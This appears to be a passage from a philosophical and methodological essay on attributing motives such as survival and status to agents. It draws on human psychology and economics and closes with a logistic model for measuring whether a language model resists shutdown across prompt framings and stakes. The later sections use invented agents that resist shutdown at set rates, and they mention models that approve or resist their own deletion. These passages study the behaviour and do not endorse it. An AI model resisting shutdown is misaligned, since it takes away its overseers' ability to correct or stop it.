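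Context can still count against a motive under the first criterion, which concerns whether the motive appears across ordinary settings. If people wanted company only when an experimenter used one particular phrase, the desire would hardly be fundamental, and it might not be a desire for company at all. But a shift of twenty or thirty points between two wordings is far too small to show that a motive fails this criterion.

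Some of the criteria are stricter than the definition of a motive requires. A devoted stamp collector has a motive to collect stamps, though most people don't share it. Likewise, someone might want to live only long enough to finish a book. Her wish to survive would derive from her wish to finish, so it would fail the seventh criterion, but she would still look both ways before crossing the road. The sixth and seventh criteria help to decide whether a motive is fundamental, and an agent can have a motive that meets neither.

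Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) apply such criteria to status in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, a review of research from several fields. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person, as distinct from power and wealth. They report that people with more status tend to have higher self-esteem and better mental and physical health. People also keep track of who ranks where, try to appear valuable to their groups, prefer settings in which they will rank higher, and react strongly to threats to their standing. The pattern holds across cultures, ages, genders and personalities.

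The wide range of behaviour is probably the strongest evidence here. The link with health is harder to interpret, because low standing can harm health but illness can also lower a person's standing. It is also hard to show that people want status for its own sake. Anderson and colleagues argue that the desire for status isn't merely a by-product of the need to belong, but respect also brings jobs, money and allies, and people could want it only for those.

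Frank (2005) offers an evolutionary reason why people might have come to care about rank itself. Even in the worst famines of early human societies there was some food, and those with relatively more resources got it. People who cared most about their relative position would have tried hardest to improve it, making them more likely to survive. If this is right, people care about rank because doing so once helped people eat, but it doesn't follow that a person who wants respect today is really after food.

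### Giving up money for status

The most direct way to find out whether people value status for itself is to test whether they will sacrifice expected earnings for a better chance of gaining it when it brings no money. *Status as a Valued Resource* (Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, 2004) reports such a test, in which participants competed for money in a two-stage game. In the status condition, success in the first stage also earned public recognition, including applause from the other participants, which had no cash value.

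Huberman and colleagues ran an experiment in several countries and found that participants valued recognition apart from any monetary consequence and gave up some material gain for it. The strength of the effect differed between countries.

This is better evidence than a survey answer because the participants paid for their choice. The recognition couldn't increase their winnings, so a desire for money doesn't explain why they pursued it. However, applause in a laboratory confers very little status, and some participants might have hoped to impress people they would meet again. The experiment shows that people will pay something for recognition, but careers and feuds are better evidence of how much they will give up for it.

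### Evidence that people want to survive

Evidence that people want to survive comes from many sources outside the laboratory, including what they pay to stay alive and how their bodies respond to danger. A driver who narrowly avoids a crash will notice her heart pounding and her hands sweating. Such responses alone don't prove much, because a reflex can protect someone who has no beliefs about the danger. An eyelid closes at a puff of air whether or not the air could do any harm. Fear is stronger evidence when it changes with a person's beliefs. A patient who is told she has a fatal illness may be terrified, then relieved a minute later when the doctor discovers that the scan was someone else's.

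Learned behavior gives stronger evidence that survival is a motive. A person who develops diabetes may have to measure her blood sugar and inject herself with insulin every day. Injections are unpleasant, and nothing in her earlier life made them attractive. She learns to give them because she believes she will die otherwise, and she would happily stop if her doctor told her she had recovered. A habit, like that of the shopper who cuts out worthless coupons, would continue after the reason for it had gone.

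People also persist when something gets in their way. Someone trapped in a burning building will try the door, and if it's locked she will try a window, shout for help, phone the fire brigade or push a wet towel under the door to keep out the smoke. These movements have almost nothing in common except that each might keep her alive. Having a separate habit for each action would not explain why she drops each one as soon as it looks useless, or why she might invent a method she has never tried.

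People seem to have a general motive to survive, though it is often weaker than narrower motives such as fear of fire, pain, heights and suffocation. A critic could argue that people have only the narrower ones, and some behavior supports this. Someone who would break a window to escape a fire may forget her blood pressure tablets for weeks, although they also affect how long she lives. But many people do take the tablets, even though high blood pressure usually causes no pain or fear, and many wear seat belts and attend cancer screening. They respond to information about their chances of dying without any immediate sensation to drive them.

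People may also care more about some parts of survival than others. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to risking immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data, radiation looked like the better plan for several patients, even though surgery may offer a longer life expectancy. These patients cared very much about surviving the next few weeks. Someone who measured only years of life would miss this, and might think they wanted survival less than someone who chooses surgery.

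### When people give up their lives

Soldiers have thrown themselves on grenades to protect others, and parents have run into burning houses to save their children. If survival is a motive, these people acted against it. The usual explanation is that another motive outweighed survival, as the shopper's hurry to catch a train outweighed her thrift.

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) studied a less dramatic version of the conflict. Surgery for advanced cancer of the larynx gives patients a better chance of survival than radiation, but they lose their normal voices. Radiation preserves normal or nearly normal speech, but only 30 to 40 percent of patients survive for three years. The researchers asked 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 managers or executives, how they would trade length of life against speech. About 20 percent would choose radiation to keep their voices. These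 seven or so people still cared about living, but they cared enough about their voices that they would accept a higher risk of death.

If we explain every failure to pursue survival by saying that something outweighed it, no behaviour could count against the motive, and we could attribute a survival motive even to a stone. The explanation is acceptable only when we can identify the competing reason and use it to predict other choices. If a volunteer chose radiation because she wished to keep her voice, she should choose surgery once surgeons can preserve the voice. She should also switch if the survival rate with radiation falls low enough. Similarly, the parent has no reason to enter the house once the child is safe outside.

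The way someone makes a sacrifice can also show that they want to survive. A firefighter who enters a burning building wears breathing apparatus and plans a way out. He accepts only the risk that the rescue requires, and his precautions are hard to explain unless he wants to come back.

### What to look for in another agent

People's motives to survive and to gain status therefore rest on several kinds of evidence, and one can look for most of them in an agent of any kind, including a language model:

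- **Stakes.** The agent tries harder when it believes that more of the outcome is at risk, and stops when it learns that nothing is.
- **Cost.** It gives up other things that it pursues in order to get or keep the outcome.
- **Means.** When one method fails, it tries others, and they have little in common except that they could bring about the same outcome.
- **Learning.** It takes up new behaviour on discovering that the behaviour helps, and drops it on discovering that it doesn't.
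- **Range.** The same concern appears in many different settings, including ones where nobody has raised the subject.
- **Conflict.** When the agent acts against the supposed motive, there is an identifiable competing reason, and the usual behaviour returns when that reason goes away.
- **Frustration.** Losing the outcome, or expecting to lose it, affects what the agent attends to and how it behaves elsewhere.
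- **Independence.** The agent still pursues the outcome when doing so serves no other goal. Only a claim that the motive is fundamental requires this.

A racing pulse requires a heart, so the list omits it. A pulse mainly helps to show that a person's internal state follows their beliefs about danger, and there may be other ways to show that, so the bodily evidence matters less than it might seem to.

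No single item is enough to establish a motive. A chess program defends its king by many different means, gives up valuable pieces to do so, and defends more urgently as the threat grows, so it would do well on the first three items. But it defends the king only within the game, and it will do nothing to stop someone from switching off the computer halfway through. The evidence that people have motives such as survival and status is convincing largely because it comes from many different parts of their lives.

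## What makes a motive stable when behaviour varies

A person who chooses surgery under one framing and radiation under another has behaved inconsistently, but whether her motive is also unstable depends on what "stable" means.

Stability can mean *uniform behaviour* (doing the same thing in all conditions), *repeatable behaviour* (doing the same thing whenever the same conditions return), or a *constant state* inside the agent that produces different behaviour in different conditions. A thermostat set to 20 degrees runs the boiler in January and leaves it off in July, so its behaviour isn't uniform, but it is repeatable because the boiler comes on whenever the room drops below 20. The setting is the constant state that explains the behaviour in both months.

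Under the invariance premise, each choice must have the same probability across equivalent wordings. For behaviour to be repeatable, the probabilities need only stay the same over time under each condition. Probabilities alone can't define a constant state, because different states can produce the same behaviour. For example, a child who says every week that seven times eight is 56 may work it out in September but recite it from memory by December.

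A motive is a constant state, but the invariance premise is about behaviour. The sceptical argument therefore also assumes that a constant state would produce the same behaviour whatever the wording.

### Masked dispositions

Philosophers have long discussed how a disposition, a tendency such as fragility or solubility, can persist without showing. On the simplest definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. A glass is fragile, for example, because it would break if someone struck it. But a glass in thick packing won't break when someone strikes it, and many philosophers say that it is still fragile and that the packing *masks* the disposition.

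An object's behaviour can fail to match its dispositions in two other ways. A *mimicker* produces the effect without the disposition. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it will break when struck if a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears it to pieces. A *fink* adds or removes the disposition in the condition that would test it, like a device that makes a live wire dead the moment a conductor touches it.

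Motives can also be masked, mimicked or removed. In the lung cancer experiments, a mistake in adding up the deaths may have masked some people's wish to live. An actor who begs for his life on stage mimics a survival motive. A man might want to live until he hears that he has a month left, then despair and stop caring, so that his motive disappears just when it would have affected what he did.

The philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that the glass in packing is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed only to break when struck *without the packing*, and David Lewis leaned towards the same description. The disagreement makes little difference to motives, because both sides accept that the glass differs from a steel cup in the same packing: the glass would break if someone unpacked it and then struck it. Similarly, one can ask what a person would do without the interference.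 Listing the deaths in each period separately was such a test, because it removed the mistake in arithmetic.

The test has to involve a change of this kind, because a record of what actually happened can't show on its own whether a disposition is masked. *On Dispositional Masks* points out that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass.

The comparison with packing is weak in one respect, because packing is outside the glass, while a reader's response to wording happens inside her. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask that object's own disposition. If a glass had a core that always kept it from breaking, we would probably just call it tough. Similarly, if the wording overrode a person's wish to live every time, it would be odd to insist that she had the wish all along.

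Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, distinguishes excusable failures to act on a belief from failures that suggest the person lacks it. Suppose Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. If he doesn't offer any to a guest because speaking would set off a bomb, he will still think and act as if the beer is there outside that strange situation. But if he denies having beer when he has understood the question and has no reason to lie, he will probably deviate from the usual pattern of belief in many other ways too, and the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise the beer is there. Schwitzgebel doubts that an explicit rule could separate the two kinds of case. One has to judge how widely the usual pattern would break down and how much the exceptions matter.

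### The dispute over personality

Psychologists spent decades on a similar problem about character. They had assumed that someone with a trait such as conscientiousness would show more of it than other people in almost any situation. They tested this by measuring whether people who ranked high in one situation also ranked high in others. A correlation of 1 would mean the ranking never changed, and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated.

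In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, based on daily records of behaviour such as how much each boy talked at meals. According to Walter Mischel's *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004), the average correlation across situations was about 0.14, which shocked Newcomb. Mischel reviewed the field in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* and found that low correlations were typical. Many psychologists read it as an attack on the whole idea of personality.

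A low correlation means that the most talkative boy at dinner may be one of the quieter ones elsewhere. Acting differently in different places isn't enough to lower the correlation, which could still be perfect if every boy talked more at dinner than during a swimming lesson.

The most common response was to average each person's behaviour over many situations. If the typical correlation between two situations is *r*, a standard formula called Spearman-Brown predicts that averages over *k* situations will correlate at

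*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With Newcomb's figures, *r* = 0.14 and *k* = 21, this comes to about 0.77. So the boys' averages could differ quite reliably even though behaviour in one situation only weakly predicted behaviour in another. Larsen's *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* reports a similar pattern in daily life. Across 3,512 randomly chosen occasions in the lives of 42 people, single responses were rarely very consistent, but each person's average level tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations.

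Some philosophers drew a more sceptical conclusion from findings like Newcomb's. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense, and that we credit people with traits because we overlook how much their situations explain. In his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, John Doris argued that people rarely have courage or honesty that holds across very different situations. He allowed that they may have narrow traits, such as courage when sailing with friends in rough weather. He therefore accepted repeatable behaviour, in the sense used above, but denied that it amounts to the broad traits we usually talk about.

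Their argument closely resembles the sceptic's argument about models, but it is easier to defend for virtues than for motives. Honesty is partly a standard of conduct, so someone who tells the truth only when she has nothing to lose isn't honest. Wanting something doesn't require meeting a comparable standard, so someone can want to be famous without wanting it enough to give up her evenings.

### The summer-camp study

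Mischel came to think that psychologists had been looking for the wrong kind of consistency. With Yuichi Shoda and others, he studied children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes the method and results.

Mischel and Shoda's team first had to decide what would count as a situation. Earlier studies had mostly used places and activities, such as the dining hall or woodworking. The team asked children and staff to describe particular children, and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions repeatedly concerned whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The team used these two features to choose five situations: another child teasing or threatening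 the child, another child approaching in a friendly way, an adult praising the child, an adult giving a warning, and an adult imposing a "time out" from the group's activity.

Observers then watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. For each situation, the researchers measured how far each child's behaviour was above or below the camp average. This removed the general effect of the situation, such as children being more aggressive when teased than when praised, and left a profile of when each child was unusually aggressive or calm. The researchers made two profiles of each child, from separate sets of encounters, and correlated them.

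One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than average when another child approached him in a friendly way. His two profiles correlated at 0.89. Another child was at his most aggressive when children approached him in a friendly way and was not especially aggressive when warned, with a correlation of 0.49. If all variation around a child's general level were noise, the correlations should average about zero. They didn't:

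| Behaviour | Average stability, all five situations | Average stability, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | 0.32 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The figures for whining and friendly talk in the unpleasant situations could be due to chance. The other figures suggest that many children had a repeatable pattern that Mischel and Shoda call *if-then*. For example, a child might lash out if an adult warns him. To explain such patterns, they proposed that each person has a network of beliefs, goals, feelings and plans that stays the same across situations. Behaviour varies because situations mean different things to the person and so activate different parts of the network.

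Mischel illustrates what such patterns can reveal by imagining two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to people who have power over him, while the other does the opposite. This difference, which the averages hide, suggests that they want different things, and one might well guess that the first cares about getting ahead.

The study is good evidence that some variation in behaviour is characteristic of the person, but the patterns were only moderately consistent. A correlation of 0.47 means that one profile accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other, and Mischel accepts that much of the variation between situations is random. The sample was also limited to children with behaviour problems, observed over one summer. Computer simulations show that a network of the proposed kind can produce both stable averages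 and stable if-then patterns, but other mechanisms might produce them too.

People also seem to judge their own consistency by their if-then patterns. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed data on 63 college students and found that those who thought of themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent from one situation to another than the rest. But their if-then patterns were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with near zero for the other students.

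### How much variation each account of mind allows

Whether a loose pattern is enough for a motive depends partly on what a motive is. We often predict people by treating them as rational, working out what they probably want and believe, and expecting them to do what serves those wants. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, interpretationism, to have wants and beliefs is to be something whose behaviour this method predicts reliably. This allows for a great deal of odd behaviour. A woman can wish to live and still choose differently on two forms, as long as attributing the wish to her lets us predict far more of what she does than we could otherwise. If two attributions predict her behaviour equally well, there may be no further fact about which is correct.

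Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism is similar but includes a person's inner life. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), he argues that having an attitude mainly means matching, closely enough, the pattern of dispositions people associate with it. In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), he gives the example of wanting his daughter to do well at school. The pattern includes helping her with what she needs, feeling disappointed when she fails, and rejecting plans that would have her drop out. These dispositions hold other things being equal, so he won't encourage her to do her homework while the house is on fire.

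Because matching a pattern is a matter of degree, Schwitzgebel expects many in-between cases. One example is Alfred, who owes much of his career to Bertie, an older manager who has since left in disgrace. Alfred tells his wife that he is grateful, and sometimes he feels it. He would react gratefully if Bertie turned up looking rumpled and insecure, but ungratefully if Bertie looked sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful. Once we have described how Alfred would act, think and feel in each case, there is nothing left to discover about whether he is really grateful.

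A third group of philosophers identifies an attitude with an inner state that causes the behaviour. For example, Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, proposes that to desire something is, roughly, for the brain's reward system to predict that it will be rewarding. This view allows behaviour to vary the most, since the inner state could stay exactly the same while other conditions or competing motives hid its effects. It also makes behaviour less conclusive evidence of a motive, because a different state could produce the same regular pattern.

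Schwitzgebel challenges the causal view with two imaginary cases. In the first, Andi has whatever inner state is sufficient, on some theory, for believing that giraffes are born six feet tall. But she says they are born much shorter, is surprised when a zookeeper corrects her, and never acts on the supposed belief. It would be strange to say that she has it. In the second case, aliens arrive who trade gold for molybdenum, enjoy the trade and plan how to get more molybdenum. Schwitzgebel thinks we should say that they value molybdenum more than gold, even if their insides turn out to be solid balsa wood.

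He is persuasive about Andi. An inner state that never affected what someone did, felt or thought wouldn't help anyone predict that person, and it wouldn't be a motive as defined here, because a motive makes an agent *tend* to bring something about. His balsa wood example is harder to accept. If nothing inside the aliens explained their trading, its continuing from one day to the next would be a coincidence, and we would have no reason to expect it tomorrow. A motive therefore needs some internal state behind it, though not necessarily the kind that human brains have.

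### Preferences that people construct when asked

These accounts mostly assume that a person has some attitude before anyone asks about it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference between two options when asked, rather than having one ready-made, and that how they construct it depends on the question.

His best-known evidence involves pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people say they would rather play the safer bet, but many of the same people ask a higher price to sell the riskier one. People seem to give more weight to the size of the prize when they set a price, and more to the chance of winning when they choose.

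If Slovic is right, people often have no settled preference for a frame to distort. The seriously ill patients who filled in advance directives may have been constructing their preferences as they read. But people have to construct preferences out of something, which can include a motive that is stable even though it leaves a particular choice open. Everyone in the betting experiments presumably wanted more money rather than less, whichever question they were answering, and was unsure only how to trade a better chance of winning against a bigger prize.

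Some economists treat choices that depend on context as mistakes, and try to recover a person's true preference by working out what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. It is hard to see what evidence there is for such an agent. A diner might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She need not have reasoned badly either time, so correcting her reasoning wouldn't reveal which one she truly prefers.

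Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the idea of a purified preference without assuming that there is a perfect reasoner inside the person. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. We can then ask what would make the diner's attitudes coherent. That seems right, but there may be several equally good ways to make them coherent, one favouring the cake and another the fruit.

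The human comparison is safer if it doesn't rely on true preferences. In the disease problem, most people probably have only a concern for the lives at stake, not a real answer that the wording hides. Likewise, nobody should expect a perfectly neutral prompt to reveal a model's "true" choice about shutdown.

### Two imagined people

Two invented people show what the different kinds of stability leave out. Nora avoids lethal options under any description she understands. She refuses a drink labelled "deadly", "fatal" or "nobody has survived this". After a chemistry course, she also refuses a drink labelled "KCN" (potassium cyanide), though she might have drunk it the week before.

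Felix recoils from the word "die". He won't buy a car battery if he reads that it may die in cold weather, and he leaves the room if he reads "roll a die" in the rules of a board game. Yet he will happily drink from a bottle marked "fatal", although he knows what the word means and doesn't want to die.

If a questionnaire used the word "die" for every lethal option and for nothing else, Nora and Felix would give identical answers. Neither behaves uniformly towards lethal drinks, since Nora would once have drunk the cyanide and Felix will drink anything with a different label. Both behave repeatably, and Felix may be the more predictable of the two, because one only has to look for the word. Each presumably has a constant state that explains the pattern. So Felix is stable in two of the three senses, yet he has no discernible motive to survive. A motive also has an object, the outcome that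 it makes the agent tend to bring about, and Felix avoids only the word "die", whereas Nora avoids death.

An interpretationist would notice this difference as soon as the labels changed. If we assume that Nora wants to live and has beliefs about which things are lethal, we can predict what she will do with labels she has never seen. The same assumption fails for Felix at the first bottle marked "fatal", and a simple rule about the word predicts his behaviour much better.

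Dispositionalism leads to almost the same verdict. Suppose Felix feels real dread and pictures his own funeral whenever he reads the word. Schwitzgebel gives feelings as much weight as actions, so Felix would match a little of the pattern for wanting to live. But he doesn't go to the doctor, look both ways before crossing the road or feel relieved when a danger passes, so he would still match far too little of it to count as an in-between case.

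On the causal view, behaviour can't settle the matter completely. Felix might have an inner state that represents death but responds only to one word, or a state that concerns only the word. Either way, the state doesn't make him tend to stay alive, so it isn't a survival motive. The causal view is more useful for a version of the example in which Felix also refuses the fatal drink, and avoids the word because he thinks reading it causes death. A wish to live, together with this false belief, then explains both behaviours. If someone convinced him that the word was harmless, he should stop avoiding it but still refuse the drink.

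Most people are probably like Nora with a touch of Felix. They avoid what they think will kill them, and they also dislike the word, though this doesn't cancel their wish to live. That dislike may partly explain why a small framing effect remained in the disease problem even when both options were described completely.

### Whether any behaviour fits some if-then pattern

If a motive can count as stable while behaviour varies with conditions, almost any behaviour can look stable. An agent that resists shutdown on Monday and allows it on Tuesday could be described as consistently resisting on Mondays. Someone defending stable motives could explain away every failure this way, which would make the word "stable" meaningless.

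The objection is correct about patterns in general. If an agent either resists or complies in each of ten situations, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of results, and a list of ten if-then statements can fit any of them. But the list only repeats what happened. A single rule chosen beforehand, such as "it resists whenever the shutdown is permanent", fits just one of the 1,024, so it is unlikely to be right by luck. A pattern should therefore have few conditions compared with the number of observations it explains.

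They should also be *projectible*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for descriptions we can reasonably extend from known cases to new ones. Call a stone "grue" if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, yet nobody expects the unexamined ones to be blue. We can test whether a pattern is projectible by trying it on new cases. The summer-camp researchers did this when they compared profiles from separate sets of encounters, and a profile that merely recorded accidents would not have reappeared. Their choice of situations mattered too. Mischel and Shoda warn that defining situations by features trivial to the people involved will produce unstable and meaningless patterns.

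Felix shows why these two requirements aren't enough. His pattern has only one condition and extends very well to new cases, but it isn't evidence of a survival motive because the condition has nothing to do with survival. For a pattern to support a motive, its conditions must also relate to the motive's object, for instance by affecting how much of it is at stake, what the agent believes about it, what the agent can do about it or what the agent would have to give up for it. The conditions must also be specific enough that the agent could fail to fit the pattern. Milligan points out in *Whimsical Desires* that if the conditions are too broad, it becomes trivial that anyone with a desire is disposed to act on it. Saying that someone would preserve her life if she were able to, other things being equal, rules out almost nothing until we say what the other things are.

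Human framing effects don't meet this last requirement either, because whether a form says "saved" or "die" has nothing to do with how many people live. But only the pattern that supports the motive has to meet it, and other influences can act on the same choice. In Nora's case, we would want to know whether her avoidance of death persists when the wording changes, and how often the wording determines her choice when the two conflict. Separating the two influences in practice takes a formal model of choice.

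There is no exact amount of interference at which a motive disappears, and Schwitzgebel would probably say there is a wide zone between having a motive and lacking it. But there is some reason to be stricter about motives than about personality traits. *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), a blog post, suggests that wild, inexplicable patterns are easier to accept in a trait like extraversion than in a belief, because having beliefs is useful for keeping track of the world and acting accordingly. A wish to live is similar. It helps explain what people do because it leads them to the same outcome by different routes as their circumstances change. If someone protected her life under half the wordings of a choice and gave it up under the rest, though she understood them all and they made no difference to what she believed or stood to gain, a wish to live would explain very little of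 her behaviour.

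## Measuring a motive's effect separately from a frame's

Economists face a similar problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. If a change of wording changes the choice, they need to work out how much of the choice reflects the person's aims and how much reflects the wording. Their methods range from a simple rule about what someone never chooses to statistical models that estimate both influences at once.

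### Choices that depend on a frame

In standard economic theory, a choice depends only on the available options. If A is the set of options, a function c(A) gives the option the person chooses. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, write the function as c(A, f), where f is the frame. The frame might be the order of candidates on a ballot, or which box a website has already ticked. A framing effect occurs when c(A, f) differs from c(A, g) for two frames f and g.

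Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating every background feature as a frame. A matchmaker choosing from the same men for two different women may reasonably pick a different man for each, because the two matches are different outcomes.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest distinguishing features of the options from parts of the frame in harder cases by imagining that someone else makes the decision for the person. The colour of a car would still matter to her, because she will be driving it, but the time of day when she would have chosen and the number she had just seen would not. By this test, whether a shutdown is permanent is a feature of the options, since it would be permanent whoever ordered it, while the order in which a prompt lists the options is part of the frame.

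Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, x counts as better than y for a given person only if she never chooses y when x is available, under any frame. Someone whose choice in the Asian disease problem reverses with the wording has chosen each option over the other, so the rule doesn't rank them. It would still rank a certain rescue of 400 people above a certain rescue of 200 if no wording ever led her to choose the smaller one. They prove that under weak assumptions the ranking never contains a cycle, with x better than y, y better than z and z better than x, however inconsistent the person's choices are.

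The rule can miss stable values. Salant and Rubinstein imagine a shopper who gives each product a fixed value, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and buys the product with the highest total. Suppose she values tea at 3 and coffee at 2. She buys tea if each has one advertisement, but she buys coffee if coffee has two and tea has one, because 4 is more than 3. She would buy any product with enough advertising, so the rule ranks no product above another, even though her values never change.

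It is also a poor fit for language models, whose answers depend partly on chance. If a model resists shutdown in 99 runs out of 100, the one exception is enough to make the claim that it "never" allows shutdown false. A useful method for models has to work with probabilities.

### People who choose the same way under both wordings

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, assume that people who would choose the same option under both wordings of a question prefer that option. They show how to estimate what these *consistent choosers* prefer, even when each person sees only one wording.

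In the disease problem, 72 percent of people chose the certain rescue under the "saved" wording and 22 percent chose it under the "die" wording. Suppose that the "die" wording can only push people towards the gamble. Then anyone who chose the certain rescue under that wording would also have chosen it under the other, so 22 percent of people would choose it under both. Likewise, the 28 percent who gambled under the "saved" wording would gamble under both. The other 50 percent go whichever way the wording pushes them. The share of consistent choosers who prefer the certain rescue is therefore

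22 / (22 + 28) = 44 percent.

This calculation is correct only if the wording pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. It goes wrong if some people gamble when they read about lives saved and take the certain rescue when they read about deaths. Such people may well exist, since some of those who switched in Tversky and Kahneman's staged game did so in the less common direction.

If 10 percent of people in the disease problem switched in the opposite direction from most, both the 22 percent and the 28 percent would include them. Only 12 percent would then choose the certain rescue under both wordings, and 18 percent the gamble, so the correct share for the certain rescue among consistent choosers would be 12 out of 30, or 40 percent. Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring people who switch in the unusual direction always moves the estimate towards 50 percent, so the true figure here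 is 44 percent or lower.

The method needs three other assumptions. Which wording a person sees must be random, or at least unrelated to their preferences. The wording must not change which option people prefer. That is doubtful if some readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. And consistent choices must reflect real preferences, which they won't if people make the same mistake under both wordings.

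Even if all the assumptions hold, the 44 percent may not apply to people in general. If we treat each answer as coming from a different person, DeKay's newer data give 69 percent under the standard wording and 72 percent with complete descriptions. In his sample, most consistent choosers preferred the certain option.

The calculation also doesn't measure the preferences of the half of the population whose choice follows the wording. The share of all people who prefer the certain rescue could be anywhere from 22 to 72 percent, and people who resist the wording may differ from those who don't. Goldin and Reck describe one reason they might differ. If choosing against a default takes effort, people may make the effort only when enough depends on it. Wording would then matter less as the stakes rise, which researchers can test by varying wording and stakes separately.

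### Varying the stakes as well as the wording

A simple model of an agent's choice about shutdown includes both influences:

logit P(resist) = a_f + b·s

Here P(resist) is the probability that the agent resists in a single run, f is the frame, and s is what the agent stands to lose, on a scale from 0 to 10. The logit of a probability P is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). It is zero when P is 50 percent, positive when P is higher and negative when P is lower. To turn a logit back into a probability, one uses

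P(resist) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a_f + b·s)).

The number a_f describes how inclined the agent is to resist under frame f when it has nothing at stake (s = 0). The coefficient b is its *stakes sensitivity*, and each extra point of stakes multiplies the odds of resistance by e^b. The agent's *switching point* under frame f is s = −a_f/b, where the logit is zero and the agent is equally likely to resist or comply.

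Consider two invented agents. Agent M has b = 0.6, with a = −3 in frame A and a = −4.8 in frame B. Agent C has b = 0, with a = 0.6 in frame A and a = −1.2 in frame B. Their probabilities of resisting are:

| Stakes | M, frame A | M, frame B | C, frame A | C, frame B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 65% | 23% |
| 3 | 23% | 5% | 65% | 23% |
| 6 | 65% | 23% | 65% | 23% |
| 10 | 95% | 77% | 65% | 23% |

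An experimenter who tested both agents only at s = 6 would get identical results and might conclude that neither cares about shutdown. At s = 10, M resists most of the time in both frames, while C behaves as it did at s = 6. Testing at only one level of stakes can't distinguish an agent that responds to what it might lose from one that responds only to the wording.

M's switching points are 5 in frame A and 8 in frame B, so changing from A to B has the same effect as lowering the stakes by three points. C has no switching point because the stakes don't affect its behaviour. M fails the invariance premise at every level of stakes, yet the stakes have a large and regular effect on its behaviour.

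The wording affects M's choices most between its two switching points. The difference between the two frames is roughly 40 percentage points at s = 6, but about 4 points at s = 0 and 18 at s = 10. Prospect theory similarly predicts that wording will change people's choices only when the size of the guaranteed rescue falls within a narrow range. A large framing effect may therefore mean only that the experimenter happened to test the agent near its switching points.

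Some human choices seem to follow M's pattern. Bernheim and Rangel discuss *coherent arbitrariness*, in which an irrelevant number that someone has just seen shifts her choices, but her choices are orderly as long as the number stays the same. In their example, the number changes how much weight she gives one good relative to another, but she always prefers more of both.

To estimate a_f and b for a language model, an experimenter can write prompts for each combination of frame and stakes, run each one many times and fit the equation by logistic regression. Mikaelson and colleagues use this kind of regression. With 100 runs per combination, a measured rate of 65 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so M's rise from 65 to 95 percent would be easy to detect.

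The size of b also depends on the model's temperature. If the answer is a single word, halving the temperature doubles the logit, and so doubles both a_f and b. At s = 6, M would then resist 77 percent of the time in frame A and 8 percent in frame B. Its switching points would still be 5 and 8, because the doubling cancels in −a_f/b. It is therefore better to compare models by their switching points than by raw values of b, though the cancellation may not be exact when a model reasons at length before it answers.

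The scale of stakes is harder to construct. A model learns about the stakes from text, so raising them usually means changing the words as well. If every high-stakes prompt said "deleted" and every low-stakes prompt said "paused", an agent like Felix, who recoils from a single word, would appear highly sensitive to stakes. The experimenter can guard against this by varying the vocabulary at every level. Even then, the scale might measure something the model doesn't treat as a loss. Hao and Ho's trained models, for example, often approved their own deletion when an identical copy would carry on elsewhere.

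### Frames that reverse the effect of the stakes

The equation assumes that b is the same in every frame, which may be false. A third hypothetical agent, R, behaves exactly like M in frame A but has a = 2.4 and b = −0.6 in frame B. At s = 6, R resists as often as M does in both frames, 65 percent of the time in A and 23 percent in B. But in frame B, R resists 92 percent of the time when it has nothing to lose and only 3 percent when it has everything to lose.

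Averaged over the two frames, R resists a little under half the time at almost any level of stakes. A regression with a single slope b would therefore estimate b as near zero, and R would look like C, even though the stakes strongly affect what R does in each frame. Estimating a separate slope, b_f, for each frame fixes this.

Salant and Rubinstein describe a human counterpart who chooses her favourite option in a good mood and her least favourite in a bad one. Anyone who knows her mood can predict her choices perfectly, but no single ranking of the options explains them all.

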